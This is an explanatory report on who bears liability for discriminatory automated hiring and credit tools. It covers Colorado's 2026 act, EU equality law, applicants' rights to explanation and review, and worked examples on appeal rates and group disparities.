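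The act does not specify how to measure relative fault. Estimating how much of a disparity came from the tool and how much from the reviewers could provide some evidence. In the earlier worked example, the averaged method attributed 8.25 of the 15 percentage points, or 55%, to the tool. But a party's share of the fault can differ from its share of the cause. The developer may deserve more than 55% of the blame if it concealed a known weakness, or less if its customer ignored a clear warning.

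Firms often agree in advance who will pay by using an indemnity, a contract term by which one party agrees to bear another's legal losses. According to Chang, Workday negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 customers, and this is part of his response to the worry that liability would cripple the industry. Most of that response fails in Colorado, where the state's act voids any term that protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in a discriminatory decision.

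The one exception is that a deployer that uses a tool in a way the developer never intended or agreed to can indemnify the developer, provided the developer met its duty to supply information. Either party may also buy insurance.

The ban stops a large developer from making a small employer pay for the developer's mistakes, and it gives both firms a reason to prevent them. But it also stops the firms from agreeing that the one better able to absorb a loss will take it on for a fee. Insurance shifts some of the risk instead, although a firm with full cover has less reason to be careful unless the insurer charges more for a poor record.

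### When one party cannot pay

Suppose a Colorado court awards a group of applicants $900,000 and finds the logistics company 60% at fault and the developer 40%. The company's share is $540,000 and the developer's is $360,000. If both can pay, the applicants receive the full award. If the developer is insolvent and has no insurance, the amount they receive depends on the form of liability.

Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint liability, the applicants can collect the full amount from either party, which can then try to recover the other's share.

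| | Both can pay | Developer insolvent: proportionate liability | Developer insolvent: joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | $540,000 | $540,000 | $900,000 |
| Developer pays | $360,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Applicants receive | $900,000 | $540,000 | $900,000 |

In the last column, the company still has a claim against the developer for $360,000, but the claim is worthless.

The main reason to put this loss on the company is that it chose the developer. It could have checked the developer's finances or insisted on insurance, while the applicants had no say in the choice. The main objection is that joint liability can be harsh on a party with little responsibility. If the company were only 10% at fault, it might have to pay the whole $900,000 instead of its $90,000 share.

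Colorado's act does not create joint liability, but it leaves in place whatever existing law allows. Other Colorado law therefore determines who would bear the missing $360,000. A company can reduce this risk by requiring its developer to carry insurance, since a policy may still pay after the developer has failed.

### The federal retreat and who can still sue

Claimants have lost much of the federal government's help since January 2025, when the EEOC took down its guidance on applying disparate-impact rules to hiring software. Chang describes the main steps that followed. An executive order in April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal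 money. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines continue this policy.

None of these steps repeals a statute, so job applicants can still sue under Title VII and state discrimination laws. Borrowers' position is less certain because the main federal statute on credit discrimination, unlike Title VII, does not mention disparate impact.

The retreat also leaves the agent theory largely intact. Chang points out that the theory rests on the statutes' wording and the common-law meaning of "agent", not on the EEOC's guidance. But the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024, and an applicant with a similar case now has little reason to expect that support. A federal agency can investigate many employers at once, while private claimants have to pay for their own experts and fight for each company's records.

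### EU equality law

The EU's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. An employer can justify a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage only if the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

EU law differs from US law mainly in the burden of proof. A claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice applied this approach to a pay system that workers could not understand. Once women showed that they earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help an applicant who receives an unexplained score.

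A claimant may still struggle to get the figures. In *Meister* (2012) the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, but that the employer's refusal to give any information can help to establish a presumption of discrimination.

These rules are aimed mainly at the employer, and national law largely determines whether an applicant can also sue the developer. New EU product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but they do not create liability for discrimination alone. An applicant would therefore usually sue the employer, which could try to recover some of the cost from the developer under their contract.

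## What consumers can and cannot be asked to do

A lawsuit is usually the last step open to someone who thinks a decision was unfair. Before that, she may have to read a notice, ask for an explanation, correct her data, request a human review or complain to a regulator. These steps can fix a mistake in her own case, but they rarely show her how the process treats other people.

### A rejected applicant under Colorado's act

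The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act requires a deployer to tell people before it uses a tool that materially influences a decision about them. A prominent notice near the online application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to find out who made the tool and what kinds of data it used. The deployer can withhold trade secrets, but it must tell her it has done so.

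The applicant can then ask for the data about her and correct factual errors. If the résumé software read six years of running a warehouse as six months, she can correct that. But the deployer does not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the software read her résumé accurately and gave her a low score for having worked in shop management, her remedy under the act is to ask for human review.

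The act limits that right to "commercially reasonable" reviews. The August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law list factors to weigh, including the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. The deployer would have to prove that a review was not reasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing. A missed job interview would probably not qualify. These details may change in the final rules.

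The time the logistics company spends on reviews depends on how many rejected applicants ask for one. It rejects 219 of its 300 applicants for one vacancy. If each review takes half an hour, 22 requests take 11 hours and 219 take about 110. The company may be able to offer this right only because few people use it.

Some reviews are too narrow to help. In one of the August draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at other evidence. If the threshold wrongly excludes many people from one group, reviews like this will confirm all of those refusals.

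In hiring, the result of a review may also come too late. An applicant might receive the company's account on day 30, ask for a review at once and, under the draft's 45-day limit, get the result on day 75. Under the draft, deployers are to suspend the decision during the review "where possible", but an employer with a post to fill may already have hired someone else.

### Explanations that people can challenge

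Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on the October draft, shows how an explanation can be true but useless. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered her "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer applied its requirement.

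The August draft required specific reasons and ruled out vague references to a deployer's internal policies. But it accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, and the applicant would not learn from that phrase that the software had counted only four months.

The October draft would also let people obtain their own score or rank. Crenshaw objects that scores often come from confidential models, which competitors or fraudsters might reconstruct, and proposes disclosing only the kinds of data used to produce the scores. A single score reveals little about a model, although someone who submitted many invented applications could learn more. Without her score, an applicant will find it hard to judge how much the tool influenced her rejection.

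### Rights in the EU and in US credit law

| Task | Colorado's 2026 act | EU law | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a tool is involved | Public notice before use | GDPR: notice of solely automated decisions. AI Act: notice of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No general right |
| Get reasons | Deployer sends them within 30 days | GDPR: on request, for solely automated decisions. AI Act: on request, for high-risk systems | Lender gives specific reasons or explains how to get them |
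| Correct data | Facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Inaccurate personal data | Errors in credit reports |
| Get human review | If commercially reasonable | GDPR: for solely automated decisions | No general right |
| Sue for a breach | No new right; the attorney general enforces the act | GDPR: yes. AI Act: complaint to a regulator | Yes |

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles anyone significantly affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a review. It also covers decisions that a person makes with a tool's help. Because of the EU's postponement, applicants may be unable to rely on this right before December 2027.

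The GDPR gives people more power to contest solely automated decisions, but those rules do not apply if a recruiter really weighs the evidence. Where they do apply, people must be given an explanation they can understand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know how the process had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

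In Colorado, a lender that sends the federal credit notice does not have to send a second notice if the federal one also meets the state act's requirements. Whether she receives one notice or two, a borrower learns why the lender refused her but not whether it would have approved a man with the same record.

California will require businesses to offer either a way to opt out of an automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it, according to Zweifel-Keegan. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. Applicants have no practical way to check whether an employer qualifies.

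### What one person cannot see

A rejected woman could use all of these rights without learning that the logistics company invites 30% of men and 21% of women to interview. Each of the 79 women it rejects receives an account of only her own rejection, and the 140 rejected men may receive letters giving the same reasons. Nine more women would have had interviews if the company had invited women at the same rate as men, but none of the 79 can tell whether she would have been one of them.

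Comparing results with friends does not help applicants much. If five women apply, there is about a 31% chance that the company will reject all of them. If it invited women at the same rate as men, the chance would still be 17%, so five rejections are only weak evidence of a disparity.

The August draft would allow, but not require, a deployer to tell applicants how often its tool produced each result. Even those figures would not reveal a disparity unless the deployer broke them down by group.

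### How often people appeal and win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. They cover refusals by staff, software or both, so they are evidence of how people respond to a refusal but do not measure the accuracy of automated decisions. Colorado's act also largely exempts health insurers and health-care providers, which follow other rules.

Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the federal programme for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. The insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), a hospital association's summary of research by the health policy organisation KFF. Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

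Appeals are much rarer in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. According to KFF figures quoted by the statistics site Likelier, people appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied claims in 2024, or 0.3%. Insurers reversed 34% of the appealed denials, or about one in 950 of all denials. Many of the other denials may have been correct. In 2023, according to KFF, 18% of denials were for administrative reasons and 12% were because the patient had exceeded a benefit limit.

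People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or can supply a missing document, so the high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage does not mean that most refusals are wrong. But even if the refusals that nobody appealed were far more accurate, many could still be mistakes. Appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals in 2024. If 20% of the 3.6 million that nobody appealed were also wrong, that would be about 730,000 more.

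Professional help may explain part of the difference between Medicare Advantage and the marketplace. A doctor can appeal for a Medicare Advantage patient before treatment, while the marketplace figures include bills that arrive afterwards. Because the two sets of figures measure different things, comparing them cannot show how much difference professional help makes.

The insurers' figures also do not show how appeals vary with income, education or language. In a survey published in 2024 by the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, fewer than half of the insured working-age adults who thought they had received a wrong medical bill challenged it. The most common reason for not doing so was not knowing they could, particularly among younger people and those with low incomes. This finding concerns medical bills, but people also cannot use a right to challenge hiring or welfare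 decisions if they do not know they have it.

### How appeals can widen a gap

Suppose a council wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people in group A and 150 in group B. In group A 40% appeal, compared with only 10% in group B, perhaps because more people in group A have a lawyer or speak fluent English. The appeal panel treats everyone alike and corrects 80% of the mistakes it sees.

| | Group A | Group B |
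|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 100 | 150 |
| Appeal | 40 | 15 |
| Win | 32 | 12 |
| Still wrongly refused | 68 | 138 |

Appeals reduce wrongful refusals from 250 to 206 but widen the gap between the groups from 50 people to 70. Abolishing appeals would narrow the gap only by leaving 44 more people without benefits they are entitled to.

Appeals are also an efficient way to find mistakes. If the council had refused 2,000 people in all, a random sample of 55 would contain about seven wrongful refusals, whereas all 55 appeals here involved one. The council therefore needs to keep appeals and make them easier for group B to use. Colorado's act requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. The August draft would also require at least two ways to submit a request, but it would require only the languages the deployer normally uses with the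 public.

### Protection or burden

Individual rights are valuable even if few people use them. The applicant may be the only person who knows that the software missed one of her jobs. The survey of US job seekers suggested that many people also want a right of review for its own sake. Complaints can alert regulators too. But from 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year only on enforcement actions and chances to fix violations, and need not report how many people asked for a review or how many succeeded.

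The main objection is that these rights leave the work of challenging decisions to people with little information or time. Derek Mobley said he had applied for 100 jobs. If someone spent two hours challenging each of 100 rejections, it would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks. An applicant may also keep quiet because she hopes to apply to the same employer again. The August draft bans retaliation, but she would struggle to prove that the employer had denied her a later interview because she complained.

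A deployer can also mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of problems. New York City's experience with its hiring law illustrates this risk. At the October hearing in Colorado, a lawyer for EPIC warned that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

An applicant can reasonably be asked to point out a job missing from her work history, because she knows her own career, but not to find a disparity that appears only in the company's records. Colorado's act gives her a way to point out the missing job but doesn't require the company to look for the disparity.

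### Collective remedies

Winning an individual appeal may change nothing for anyone else. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to average people's yearly income across fortnights, then demanded that they repay welfare benefits. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, and the scheme continued for more than two years. A class action later secured A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds. Robodebt's fault was unlawful debt collection rather than discrimination, but a biased process could survive individual appeals in the same way.

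Representative actions let people pool their evidence and costs, but human review can make such actions harder to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. A shared tool can give claimants the common practice that those women lacked, but an employer may reply that its recruiters decided each case separately.

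EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. It defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, which may exclude job applicants.

Trade unions can collect figures that no worker has alone. A union brought the *Danfoss* case after comparing the pay of 157 workers and finding that men earned 6.85% more on average. Unions are less useful to applicants, who have not yet joined the workforce and seldom know one another.

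Equality bodies, public institutions that promote equal treatment, can act without waiting for a victim to come forward. In *Feryn* (2008), Belgium's equality body challenged an employer who had said publicly that he would not hire "immigrants". The EU Court of Justice held that this could be discrimination even without an identifiable victim. When the bias is in an employer's software, there is no such public statement, so an equality body would need access to the employer's records.

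Outsiders can use published outcomes to decide where to look. US health insurers must now publish figures on refusals and appeals, which KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) examines. NAIC consumer representatives (2026), who speak for consumers before US insurance regulators, report that 43% of marketplace appeals succeeded, with a range of 16% to 54%. Regulators have good reason to investigate a range that wide.

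But the figures are too coarse to explain the differences. According to Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*, insurers have to publish percentages but not the number of requests. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* adds that they do not have to give reasons or break the figures down by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that federal inspectors had to investigate separately to document high refusal rates for some types of care after a hospital stay. Employers' figures would need to include counts and final decisions for each group, with small groups combined to protect privacy.

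### What a deployer should do with appeals

Colorado's August draft would require a deployer to record who conducted each review, what evidence they had, what they decided and why. It does not require a record of the person's group. A deployer needs that too, stored where the reviewer cannot see it, because the overall number of appeals can hide large differences. The logistics company's results for a year might look like this:

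| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2,240 | 1,264 |
| Appealed | 112 (5%) | 38 (3%) |
| Won their appeal | 28 (25%) | 19 (50%) |
| Wrongly rejected, in a random 200 who did not appeal | 4 (2%) | 14 (7%) |
| Estimated wrongful rejections without an appeal | 43 | 86 |

Appeal rates alone could mislead a manager into thinking that women had less to complain about, because women appealed less often. Their higher success rate could mean that the company wrongly rejected more of them, or that they appealed only when they had a very strong case. The random sample helps to settle the question, because it suggests that about 86 women were wrongly rejected and never appealed. With a sample of 200, the true figure could be between about 50 and 140.

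The company should then check the successful appeals for a common cause. Suppose 12 of the 19 women who won had been shop managers. The company can report the likely fault to the developer and stop using the scores for people with that background until the fault is fixed. It can also reread every rejected application from former shop managers, both men and women, and offer suitable applicants an interview for the next vacancy without waiting for them to appeal.
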